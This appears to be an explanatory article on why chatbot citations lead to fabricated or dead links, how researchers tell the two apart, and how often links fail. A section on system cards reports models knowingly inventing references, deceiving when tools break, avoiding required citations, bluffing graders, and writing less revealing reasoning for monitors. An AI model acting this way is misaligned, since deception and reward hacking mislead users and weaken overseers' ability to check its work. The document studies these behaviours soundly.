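# Fabricated and dead links in language model answers, and how to verify them

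## What is the difference between a fabricated link and a dead one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, using patterns from a very large body of training text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their answers often include links meant to show where a statement comes from. Some of these links don't open because they are fabricated, and others because they are dead. A fabricated link is a web address (URL) that the model wrote and that never existed. Researchers usually call it a "hallucinated URL". A dead link, which some papers call "stale", points to a page that once existed but is now gone. The reader may see the same error page in both cases. The neutral term "non-resolving link" covers any link that returns an error or fails to connect.

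The distinction matters because dead and fabricated links need different fixes. A dead link may have been good evidence when it was published, and a saved copy can often restore it, whereas a fabricated link was never evidence. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, point out that dead links call for a fresher search index or a check after writing, while fabricated ones call for a better way of generating URLs.

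How a system gets its addresses depends on its type. A model answering from memory alone has only what it learned in training, so it generates an address the way it generates any other text, without a page to copy it from. A search-augmented model can run web searches while it answers and copy addresses from the results. A deep research agent searches and reads in many steps and then writes a long cited report; the two that Rao and colleagues examined cited about 41 and 113 links per question. Models that can search don't always do so. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models that could search. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825, and both answered the rest from memory.

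### What happens when someone opens a link

In the invented address `https://news.portellery.example/2023/03/leaf-blowers`, the domain is `portellery.example`, the name that an organisation registers and pays for. The `news` before it is a subdomain, which the domain's owner can create without registering anything further. Everything after the domain is the path, which identifies one page on the site. Only the site's owner can put a page at a given path, although anyone can type a plausible one. If a domain is unregistered, however, anyone may buy it and put pages there.

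The browser first looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that maps names to the numerical addresses of machines. If the name has no entry, the browser never reaches a website. Otherwise, it sends a request for the path, and the server returns a three-digit status code, usually with a page attached. The RFC Editor publishes the list of codes as part of the standard for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers share. Codes in the 200s mean success, the 300s redirect the browser to another address, the 400s report a problem with the request, and the 500s report a fault at the server. The most relevant codes here are 200 (OK), 403 (Forbidden) and 404 (Not Found).

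Under the HTTP standard, whose wording parlov reproduces in its documentation, a 404 does not indicate whether a page's absence is temporary or permanent. A server may also send a 404 to hide a page that exists but that the visitor has no right to see. A separate code, 410 (Gone), is for pages whose owner knows that the loss is probably permanent. Dead links would be much easier to tell from fabricated ones if servers used 410 consistently, but they rarely do.

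### The ways a cited link can fail

A citation can be wrong even if its link opens. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about leaf blowers in the fictional city of Port Ellery with five sentences, each followed by a link. The left-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the answer.

| Sentence in the answer | Cited address | What a visitor finds | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council banned petrol leaf blowers in March 2023. | `portellery.example/ordinances/2023/blower-ban` | Error 404. The city's site is real but never had a page at this path. | Fabricated |
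| About 200 residents came to the hearing. | `elleryherald.example/2022/11/blower-hearing` | Error 404. The newspaper ran the story and later deleted its old articles. | Dead |
| The city pays a rebate on electric blowers. | `portellery.example/rebates` | A page about water heaters, which replaced an older list of rebates. | Live, but the wrong page |
| Petrol blowers reach 80 decibels at the user's ear. | `noiseagency.example/leaf-blowers` | A page on blower noise that gives 80 decibels at a distance of 15 metres. | Live and relevant, but no support for the claim |
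| Contractors can apply online for an exemption. | `portellery-permits.example` | A form asking for card details. The city never owned this domain; a fraudster registered it. | Live and hostile |

An automated check of whether each link opens would flag the ordinance and the newspaper story and pass the other three, but it would not show which of the two flagged links had once been real. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests citations at three levels of increasing difficulty: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the specific claim. Models do far worse on the last level than on the first. The rebate link fails on topic, and the noise link fails on support. The hostile link could pass all three levels, because whoever owns the page can fill it with relevant text that agrees with the answer.

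Researchers also count fewer links as fabricated than the ordinary meaning of the word would include. Rao and colleagues define hallucinated URLs as a subset of those that don't resolve, so their count excludes the invented permit address once the fraudster's page is up.

### How many links die without a model's help

Web pages disappear all the time, a process known as link rot. For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web snapshots, with roughly equal numbers for each year from 2013 to 2023. All the pages existed when Common Crawl collected them, but a quarter were gone by October 2023. In most of these cases (16 percent of the sample), the page was missing but the rest of the site still worked. The other 9 percent had vanished along with their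 whole domain. The share of missing pages was 38 percent for those collected in 2013 and 8 percent for those collected in 2023, roughly half a year after the snapshot.

The better baseline for judging AI answers is probably the failure rate of links that people have placed on pages still online. Chapekis and colleagues found that 5 percent of the outside links on news pages were broken, as were 6 percent of links on government pages and 11 percent of the references on English Wikipedia. These counts are conservative, because the team counted a page as lost only if its domain had no DNS entry or its server returned one of nine error codes, and treated every ambiguous case as alive. If one in ten links in a chatbot's answer fails, that is about the same rate as for Wikipedia's references, so the reader can't assume that all the failed links were fabricated.

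Legal citations look worse, partly because they were tested more strictly. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014), in *Perma*, gathered links from three Harvard law journals, going back to the late 1990s, and from US Supreme Court opinions. Research assistants checked whether each page still showed the cited material. *Perma* distinguishes link rot, where the address no longer serves any content, from "reference rot", where the address works but the cited information has changed or gone. A blog post, *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024), uses a similar term, "content drift", for an address that now leads to different content. In *Perma*'s headline figures, more than 70 percent of the journal links and 50 percent of the Supreme Court links no longer produced the cited material.

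The Supreme Court figure is sound. The team found 555 links, opened every one that returned a 200, and saw the cited material at 277 of them. The journal figure is too high because the team checked a sample with a much larger share of broken links than the journals contain, so as to get enough examples of each error code. Weighting the hand-checked results by the actual mix of codes, and counting every link with an error code as lost, gives about 55 to 62 percent, depending on the journal.

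That is still more than half. But most accounts of the study repeat the larger number, sometimes with a different meaning. Rao and colleagues write in their main text that over 70 percent of *Harvard Law Review* links "no longer resolve", but the share is about a third based on the status codes. Their appendix describes the finding correctly. The error in the main text is a small example of citing a real, relevant source that does not support the sentence.

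### The archive test, step by step

Since a 404 cannot separate a dead link from a fabricated one, researchers look for traces of the page somewhere else. The usual place is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. Rao and colleagues' version of the test runs like this:

1. A script sends the server a HEAD request, which fetches the status code without the page itself. The script identifies itself as an ordinary browser, so that fewer sites turn it away.
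2. If the server returns 403, 405 or 501, the trouble may lie with the type of request, so the script tries again with a GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page.
3. Any remaining code in the 400s or 500s makes the link non-resolving, and so does a timeout or a failed connection. The exception is 403, which the authors leave out because it usually means that the site blocks automated visitors.
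4. The script looks up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine.
5. If the archive holds a copy from any date, the link gets the label "stale", meaning dead. If it holds none, the label is "hallucinated", meaning fabricated.

Small changes to step 3 move links from one label to another. Rao and colleagues released a tool, urlhealth, that applies a stricter rule than the one in their survey, and Amani and colleagues chose a rule between the two.

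| Server's response | Survey by Rao and colleagues | urlhealth | Amani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Live | Live | Live |
| 404 | Archive lookup | Archive lookup | Archive lookup |
| 410 | Archive lookup | Unknown | Archive lookup |
| 403 | Not counted as a failure | Unknown | Unknown |
| 500s | Archive lookup | Unknown | Unknown |
| No connection | Archive lookup | Unknown | Unknown |

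The bottom row affects links whose domain the model invented. If nobody has registered the domain, the DNS lookup fails and no status code arrives. Under the two stricter rules, the link then counts as "unknown", even though it is a very clear case of fabrication. The stricter rules are still reasonable, because a failed connection or a server fault may be over in an hour.

### Where status codes mislead

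Some broken links still return a success code. A "soft 404" is an error page that the server sends with a 200. A catch-all redirect sends visitors from any unrecognised path to the home page, which also returns a 200. Both are common. Among the journal links that returned a 200 in Zittrain and colleagues' study, between 14 and 22 percent redirected to another page, and a further 7 to 11 percent led to a soft 404. When the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia moved to its own domain in 2001, all the old links to its individual documents began to lead to its new home page. If a model invents a path on a site like that, a checker that relies on the status code will count the link as live and never look for it in an archive.

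Other sites can make working links look dead. Academic publishers often return a 403 to any visitor that looks automated, and busy sites return a 429 (Too Many Requests). In Rao and colleagues' set of expert questions, urlhealth could not classify 5,898 of 29,384 distinct links, about a fifth. The researchers opened a sample of 600 of these in a headless browser, a real browser that a script operates without a screen. They judged 89 percent to be "not dead" and 11 percent dead. Nearly all the links that had returned a 429, mostly to the discussion site Reddit, opened normally, but almost half of those that had failed to connect were dead.

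Of the 383 links that returned a 403, 99.7 percent are reported as "not dead", and elsewhere in the paper as "99.7% live". That is too strong, because only 15.9 percent displayed a real page, while 83.8 percent ran into a paywall or some other block. A block shows that the publisher's site is running, but not that the article exists, since a site can put the same block in front of every path, real or invented. *ScholarEval* (2025), which describes a system for judging research ideas against the literature, reports the same problem. When links were opened by hand, many publishers returned a 403, or even a 200, for addresses that did not lead to the cited paper. *ScholarEval* therefore counts only 404, 410 and 500-range codes as failures and calls the result a lower bound.

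How a survey counts links to a single site can affect the results more than any of this. Reddit links made up 18 percent of GPT-5.1's citations in the survey. Rao and colleagues counted them all as live after individual links opened in spot checks. Counting them all as failures would have raised the model's non-resolving rate from 8.5 to 26.7 percent.

### Where the archive misleads

Looking up a link in the Wayback Machine can give the wrong answer in both directions. A fabricated link sometimes passes for dead because the archive's crawler saved a soft 404 or a redirect at an address that never held a page. If a real page disappeared before anyone archived it, no copy exists and its link counts as fabricated.

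Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates "conservative lower bounds", meaning that the true rates should be higher if anything. This is partly justified, because they leave out blocked and unclassified links, some of which are surely dead or invented (they estimate that about 649 of the 5,898 unclassified links do not work). But they also list gaps in the archive among their reasons, and gaps raise the measured rates, because a dead link with no snapshot looks fabricated. The same footnote concedes that missing snapshots "over-count hallucinated" links. In describing their method, they wrongly argue that incomplete coverage can make a fabricated link look dead, a mistake that can happen only if the archive holds something at the address.

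A little algebra makes the direction plain. Among the non-resolving links, let *F* be the number that are truly fabricated and *D* the number truly dead. Let *c* be the share of dead pages that the archive has saved, and *s* the share of fabricated addresses at which it happens to hold something anyway. The test then reports this many fabricated links:

*F* × (1 − *s*) + *D* × (1 − *c*)

The test's count of fabricated links is a lower bound on *F* only if the fabricated links it misses, *F* × *s*, outnumber the dead links that it counts as fabricated because the archive missed them, *D* × (1 − *c*). If 40 of 100 non-resolving links are fabricated and 60 are dead, with *s* at 5 percent and *c* at 80 percent, the test counts 38 + 12 = 50 links as fabricated, which is ten too many. With *c* at 45 percent, it counts 71.

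Nobody has measured *c* for the pages that chatbots cite, but data from Amani and colleagues suggest it may be low. They collected real conversations from volunteers, so they could see which cited addresses ChatGPT's own search tool had returned. Of 159,580 such links, 3,190 were labeled "hallucinated" and 2,566 dead. An address that a search engine returned was very likely a real page when the engine indexed it. If all of them were, the archive had copies of only 45 percent of the missing pages, and the other 55 percent were mislabeled. This estimate is rough, because some of the addresses may have been malformed or carried tracking codes that no archive crawler would request. Still, the "hallucinated" label was about twice as common among links from search (2.0 percent) as among those ChatGPT apparently wrote from memory (1.0 percent), the reverse of what one would expect if the label closely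 tracked invention. Amani and colleagues also call their count a conservative lower bound, though they add that a missing archive copy makes fabrication likely rather than certain.

The gaps in the Wayback Machine are also growing. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) names *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and Reddit among the organisations that limit or block the archive, largely because they fear AI companies will use it to collect their material. By June 2026 more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis reported in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). If one of those sites deletes a story that the archive never saved, a model's accurate link to it will look fabricated under the archive test.

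## Why do language models invent addresses and references?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of one. For example, a model may split the name DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the step. When the model writes an address from memory, no step checks whether it leads to a real page.

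Addresses and references are easy to imitate because they follow strict patterns. A city may organize the web addresses of its rules by type and year, and a journal reference gives the authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages in a fixed order. These patterns recur throughout the training text, but the address of a particular page may appear once or never. The model can therefore write a convincing address for a page that its training text never mentioned.

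### Almost right is still wrong

Rewording a web address breaks it, even though most sentences can be reworded without losing their meaning. If Port Ellery does publish its leaf blower ordinance at `portellery.example/bylaws/2023/leaf-blower-ban`, but the chatbot wrote `portellery.example/ordinances/2023/blower-ban`, the chatbot's link will not lead to the ordinance.

| Part | Chatbot's version | Real version | Match |
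|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | `portellery.example` | `portellery.example` | Yes |
| Section | `ordinances` | `bylaws` | No |
| Year | `2023` | `2023` | Yes |
| Subject | `blower` | `leaf-blower` | No |
| Last word | `ban` | `ban` | Yes |

Three parts out of five match, and the visitor gets the same 404 as if none had.

Even a much better guesser would often get the whole address wrong. To use made-up numbers, if each of the five parts had a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole address would be right about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). At 99 percent per part, it would be right about 95 percent of the time, and at 70 percent, about 17 percent. In real addresses, the parts are not independent. They tend to all come out right together if the address appeared often in training, but if it never appeared, the chance of getting a part like the subject words right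 may be far below 90 percent.

A small error matters less in a reference than in an address, since a reader can usually find a paper even if its page numbers are wrong. But the same process also produces references to works that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The correct title is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university and a date one year off. The other two gave equally plausible titles, but one named Harvard and 2005 and the other MIT and 2007.

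Some invented titles look like splices of real ones. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found many of these among computer science titles. One was "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". A real paper has the same title except that it ends "for Grid Computing", and another is called "Access Control in Cloud Computing".

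Systems that search may do something similar with addresses. Rao and colleagues suggest that when a deep research agent combines many pages into one report, it blends the patterns of their addresses into new addresses. They also found no archived copy of any non-resolving link from four OpenAI models with search. Real search results would normally include a few dead pages that the archive had saved, so these models may have written the addresses from memory. However, each model had only about 20 to 35 failed links, and Rao and colleagues could not see inside the systems to confirm either explanation.

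### Facts that appear only once

The piece-by-piece account explains how a model gets an address wrong, but not why it writes one when it could decline. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, think writing one token at a time matters little here, because people also produce one word at a time. They attribute the errors to the goals of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to match the probabilities of a very large body of text. The result is a base model. To show that base models must make errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. They imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors. Any language model can act as the sorter: if it gives a statement more than a certain probability, count that as a vote for "valid". They then prove that

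error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible errors. For addresses the ratio is tiny, since a page has one or a few correct addresses and countless plausible wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration by comparing how often the model's output and the training text fall above the probability threshold. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its score by rescaling its probabilities. So a model that can't tell true addresses from false ones will write false ones.

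Sorting fails when the facts have no pattern to learn. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate is at least roughly the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample appear only once, the next item has about a one in five chance of being new. A base model has no information about the new items, but it imitates text in which people state such facts, so it makes one up.

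Suppose the training text contains 100 million examples that each pair a page with its address. Popular pages account for 80 million of them, and each of the other 20 million is for a page that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20 percent. The theorem subtracts a correction for sample size, about 1.5 percentage points here (it would be 12 points for a million examples). A well-calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 18 percent of questions drawn from the same mix wrong. The singleton rate is a share of examples rather than of distinct pages. If there are one million popular pages, 20 million of the 21 million distinct pages appear only once, but the bound is still about 18 percent.

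Addresses only partly fit this theoretical model. The year in a path is often easy to infer, but the exact words at the end may be as arbitrary as a birthday. If a site's addresses were perfectly regular, a language model could write correct ones for pages that were not in its training data, and the theorem would not apply.

What counts as a fact is also disputed. The 2025 paper extends earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework has no notion of truth apart from the source text. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, so even a correctly guessed address would count as a hallucination if it never appears in the source. The earlier framework also covered only text written without a prompt. The 2025 version adds prompts and the option of answering "I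 don't know", and it allows any division of statements into valid and wrong, so the criticism applies less to it.

A more important limit is that the theorem concerns base models, which few people use. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, but that matters little to someone who wants a working link.

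### Why a guess pays

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent things after this stage because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors.

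They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*). Take the address that has a 59 percent chance of being right:

- With *t* at 0, the usual scoring, a guess is worth 0.59 on average, so guessing wins.
- With *t* at 0.5, an error costs 1 point and a guess is worth 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18. Guessing still wins.
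- With *t* at 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess is worth 0.59 − 1.23 = −0.64, and the model should decline.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report issued with the model, compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which they answered without web access.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
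| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models gave almost the same number of right answers, but o4-mini was wrong nearly three times as often. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would still rank o4-mini first. The newer model made fewer errors almost entirely by declining to answer, so developers can greatly reduce guessing without teaching a model more facts.

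This doesn't prove that benchmarks cause the guessing, because Kalai and colleagues surveyed scoring rules but did not train one model under two rules and compare the results. Benchmarks also affect a model only as far as its developers train towards them. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI describes a more direct way that training can encourage guessing. Reinforcement learning trains a model to get high scores from a grader, and a bluff that fools the grader gets a high score. A grader that never opens the links would reward an invented reference as much as a real one.

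Search weakens the pressure to guess but doesn't remove it, because the same scoring still favours answering over admitting ignorance when a search finds nothing useful. The framework also treats all errors alike. This is a serious simplification for references, because a real paper cited with the wrong year counts the same as a paper that never existed.

### Why different models invent the same name

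Different language models often invent the same things, which would almost never happen if invention were random. The best evidence comes from software packages, which programmers install by name from a public store called a package registry. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models from four companies the same programming questions and collected the names of packages that didn't exist. For an average pair of models, about 22 percent of the names invented by either model were invented by both.

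Churilov suggests two causes. One is that companies train their models on much the same public web pages, where tutorials often call a package by something other than its registered name. For instance, the image library that Python programmers install as Pillow appears in code as PIL. If thousands of pages use the informal name, every model trained on them may treat it as the one to install.

The other cause is that models apply a naming convention too broadly. The web framework Ember has modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look exactly like the names of packages in the npm registry. These modules come only as part of Ember's main package, but all five models told users to install them separately.

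These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately. The closest pair, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, shared 34 percent of their combined invented names, and Churilov could not tell whether shared text or shared habits caused this. Having the same developer doesn't seem to matter much, since two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, overlapped by only 18 percent. About half of the names that all five models invented were a single edit away from a real package. This suggests that many shared inventions are near misses of the same real name, though registries are now so crowded that some are bound to be close by coincidence. Either cause would also apply to web addresses, which have their own informal names and conventions.

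### Can a model tell that a reference is invented?

Agrawal and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models that are now long out of date. They chose 200 computer science topics and asked each model for five existing references on each topic. They searched the web for each model's 1,000 titles in quotation marks and counted a title as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand and agreed with the search on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 47 percent of its titles, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 invented 66 percent. The researchers had asked for five titles and nothing else, which left the models little room to decline.

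The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in fresh sessions. They asked directly whether each work existed, and indirectly by asking three separate times who wrote it. The model then compared the lists of authors. They based the indirect method on police interviews, in which witnesses who invent a story tend to disagree on details. If a paper is real and well known, the model should name the same authors each time.

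Both methods worked fairly well for GPT-4. Given one real and one invented title, the author question would rank the real one higher about 88 percent of the time and the best direct question about 89 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Asking about authors worked better than asking directly for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, but neither method was much use for the smallest Llama 2. Combining the methods gave the best results for every model.

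Asking the model who wrote a reference failed as a check when an invented title suggested an obvious author. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as the authors all three times it was asked. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model can therefore answer consistently because it strongly associates the names with a similar title.

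Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the models already contained information that could have prevented many of the invented references, so the fault lies partly in how they generate text. That seems right, but extracting the information took 30 yes-or-no answers and three lists of authors for each title, and the researchers call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive". They also concede that looking titles up in a publication index would be more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite later work that uses inconsistent answers to detect other kinds of false statement, as well as studies in which a model's internal activity helps predict whether it is right.

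### Mistake or dishonesty?

An invented reference is a mistake if the model's own information indicates that the work is real, but closer to dishonesty if that information indicates that the work is invented and the model presents it as real anyway. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning offers some evidence of which case applies, because it may mention that the reference is invented.

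For its *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o to check o1's reasoning and answers to 102,443 artificial prompts for deception. GPT-4o flagged 180 responses. OpenAI classed 43 of these as "intentional hallucinations", in which o1 made something up and its reasoning contained evidence that it was aware of this. They occurred mainly when a prompt asked for articles, websites or books that o1 could not check without internet access. In one example, a user asked for papers on a problem with detectors. The model's reasoning suggested that it couldn't look up references, but its answer gave four. OpenAI could not find the first, a 2018 article in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, in a quick search.

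The 43 cases are 0.04 percent of all responses, but most prompts presumably didn't ask for references, so this figure doesn't show how often the model knowingly invents references when asked for them. OpenAI found no deception for any purpose beyond satisfying the request, and it warns that the model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

A reply in the Alignment Forum discussion *Why is o1 so deceptive* argues that a similar case, a link to a brownie recipe that may not exist, could be an honest mistake. Models remember many real addresses without searching, and the baking site in the link is real and has many brownie recipes. When the commenter questioned GPT-4o about the link, it treated the address as genuine. This makes an honest mistake plausible, but GPT-4o is a different model, so its answers can't establish what happened inside o1. Both explanations probably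 apply to some cases. The o1 examples are hard to explain as simple misremembering when its reasoning includes a statement that it can't look anything up. When an address is only slightly wrong, there is usually no sign of anything but error.

OpenAI's later system cards cover deception more broadly. While training GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools such as web browsing and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish the task. In a test with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 11 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the earlier o3. In realistic conversations, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 2.1 percent of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 4.8 percent of o3's for deception of any kind. About a fifth of such flags are false alarms.

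The newer model did worse in one category. It sometimes chose not to cite sources when its instructions required citations. OpenAI adds that in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. Training that punished missing citations without checking the ones supplied would encourage a model to invent sources. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours the company tracks.

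OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simpler test, in which the model gets a task that needs a search but has no working search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. The test measures whether the model admits the limitation, which is not quite the same as whether it invents references. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information in its reasoning, so the absence of such information is now weaker evidence that an error was an honest mistake.

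OpenAI relies less on the model's honesty for its deep research agent. The *Deep research system card* lists two remedies for hallucination: training the model further, including to rely more on search, and putting links beside the text so that readers can check the sources.

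## How often do links in AI answers fail?

Published failure rates for links in AI answers range from almost zero to 77 percent. The lowest figures come from recent models that search the web before they answer, and the highest comes from a test in which early AI search tools had to give the address of a specific news article. In everyday chatbot answers that use web search, about 0.5 to 3.5 percent of links are dead or fabricated, and automated checks can't classify another 8 to 10 percent.

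### Long answers to research questions

Rao and colleagues based their main figures on DRBench, a benchmark of 100 research questions in Chinese and English on finance, science and technology. Its creators had already collected answers from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues extracted every web address from the answers of ten of these systems and ran the archive test, which looks for a saved copy of each link that fails.

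| System | Links | Links per question | Non-resolving | Fabricated | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 6 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 24 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
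| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 3 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 3 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 4 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

These rows add up to 23,269 links. The total in the paper's abstract, 53,090, apparently covers all the systems in the benchmark, including the 13 that Rao and colleagues left out. They excluded three of those because every link was classified as fabricated but the data on whether it opened was missing. The order of the smaller OpenAI models means little because each had only a few hundred links. GPT-4.1's fabrication rate, for example, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.0 to 7.7 percent.

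Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate links more often than search-augmented models do, at 10.7 percent against 4.8 percent. But the agents' figure pools only two products, whose fabrication rates differ almost fourfold, and Google's supplied 73 percent of the links. The figure is therefore better evidence about Google's product in 2025 than about deep research agents in general. OpenAI's agent had a lower fabrication rate than six of the eight search-augmented models. Its links failed more often than those of any search-augmented model, but about two thirds of the failed links had an archived copy, so they probably led to real pages that had since gone dead. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to citing pages it has opened, but they couldn't confirm this.

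The number of bad links per report matters to a reader as much as the rate. An average report from Google's agent contained about 15 fabricated links and 6 dead ones. An average report from OpenAI's agent contained 1 or 2 fabricated links and about 3 dead ones.

The zeros in the last column belong to the four OpenAI models that may have written addresses from memory. The zeros probably aren't due to chance. The models had about 109 failed links in total, and if one in twenty had been a dead page with an archived copy, the probability of finding none would be less than 1 in 200. Another possible explanation is that the addresses ended in tracking codes, which could have made the archive lookups fail.

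Rao and colleagues also report that citing more links does not make each link more reliable, and that the relationship is "if anything, inverse". The first claim is right, but the second depends heavily on Google's agent, which cited the most links and had the highest fabrication rate. The models with the next four highest rates cited only three or four links per question, while OpenAI's agent cited 41 and had one of the lowest rates.

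### Questions from experts in 32 fields

For their larger dataset, Rao and colleagues used ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions that specialists wrote about their own fields. They put the questions to three search-augmented models and asked for scholarly sources. Of the 168,021 links they collected, 8.2 percent did not resolve.

This figure measures something different from the DRBench rates. Rao and colleagues took the addresses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 from the search tools' lists of results and sources, not from the text of the answers. Those lists can include pages that the model never cited. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they used the list of sources that Google attaches to an answer. A search engine seldom returns an address that never existed, so most of these failures were probably dead pages or sites that did not respond properly to the script. Rao and colleagues give only non-resolving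 rates for this dataset, but in their conclusion they apply the DRBench range of 3 to 13 percent fabricated links to both datasets.

The rates vary by field, but not in the same way for each model.

| Field | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.7% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Classical studies | 13.8% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 11.1% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 7.1% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
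| Psychology | 8.6% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| History | 10.1% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| Engineering and technology | 7.2% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Business | 6.6% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| All 32 fields | 8.5% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 8.2% |

The high combined failure rate for medical links comes mostly from Claude. Rao and colleagues call medicine "consistently problematic" across the three models, but GPT-5.1 did better in medicine than it did overall, and Gemini was only about one point worse. They suggest that medical pages move or disappear as guidelines change, but this should have affected all three models. The cause may instead be the sites that Claude's search tool tends to return. Claude had the highest share of links that returned a 403 error (17 percent), mainly from academic publishers. The survey did not count those as failures, but a publisher that blocks a script in some other way,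 such as by letting the request time out, would have raised Claude's rate.

Across the three models, too, the failure rate did not rise or fall steadily with the number of links per question. GPT-5.1 had 46, Claude 28 and Gemini 11. Gemini had the lowest failure rate, but Claude's was higher than GPT-5.1's.

### Everyday conversations

To study how people ordinarily use chatbots, Amani and colleagues recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek through Prolific, a site where people sign up to take part in studies. European data protection law entitles users to a copy of their chat history, and the participants requested theirs and donated it. The researchers obtained 171,264 conversations, along with records of the chatbots' searches, the results and the sources cited in their answers.

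| Platform | Users | Cited links | Opened | Labeled fabricated | Labeled dead | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 168,510 | 86.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 102 | 5,668 | 88.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| Grok | 100 | 1,950 | 91.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 7,610 | 88.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

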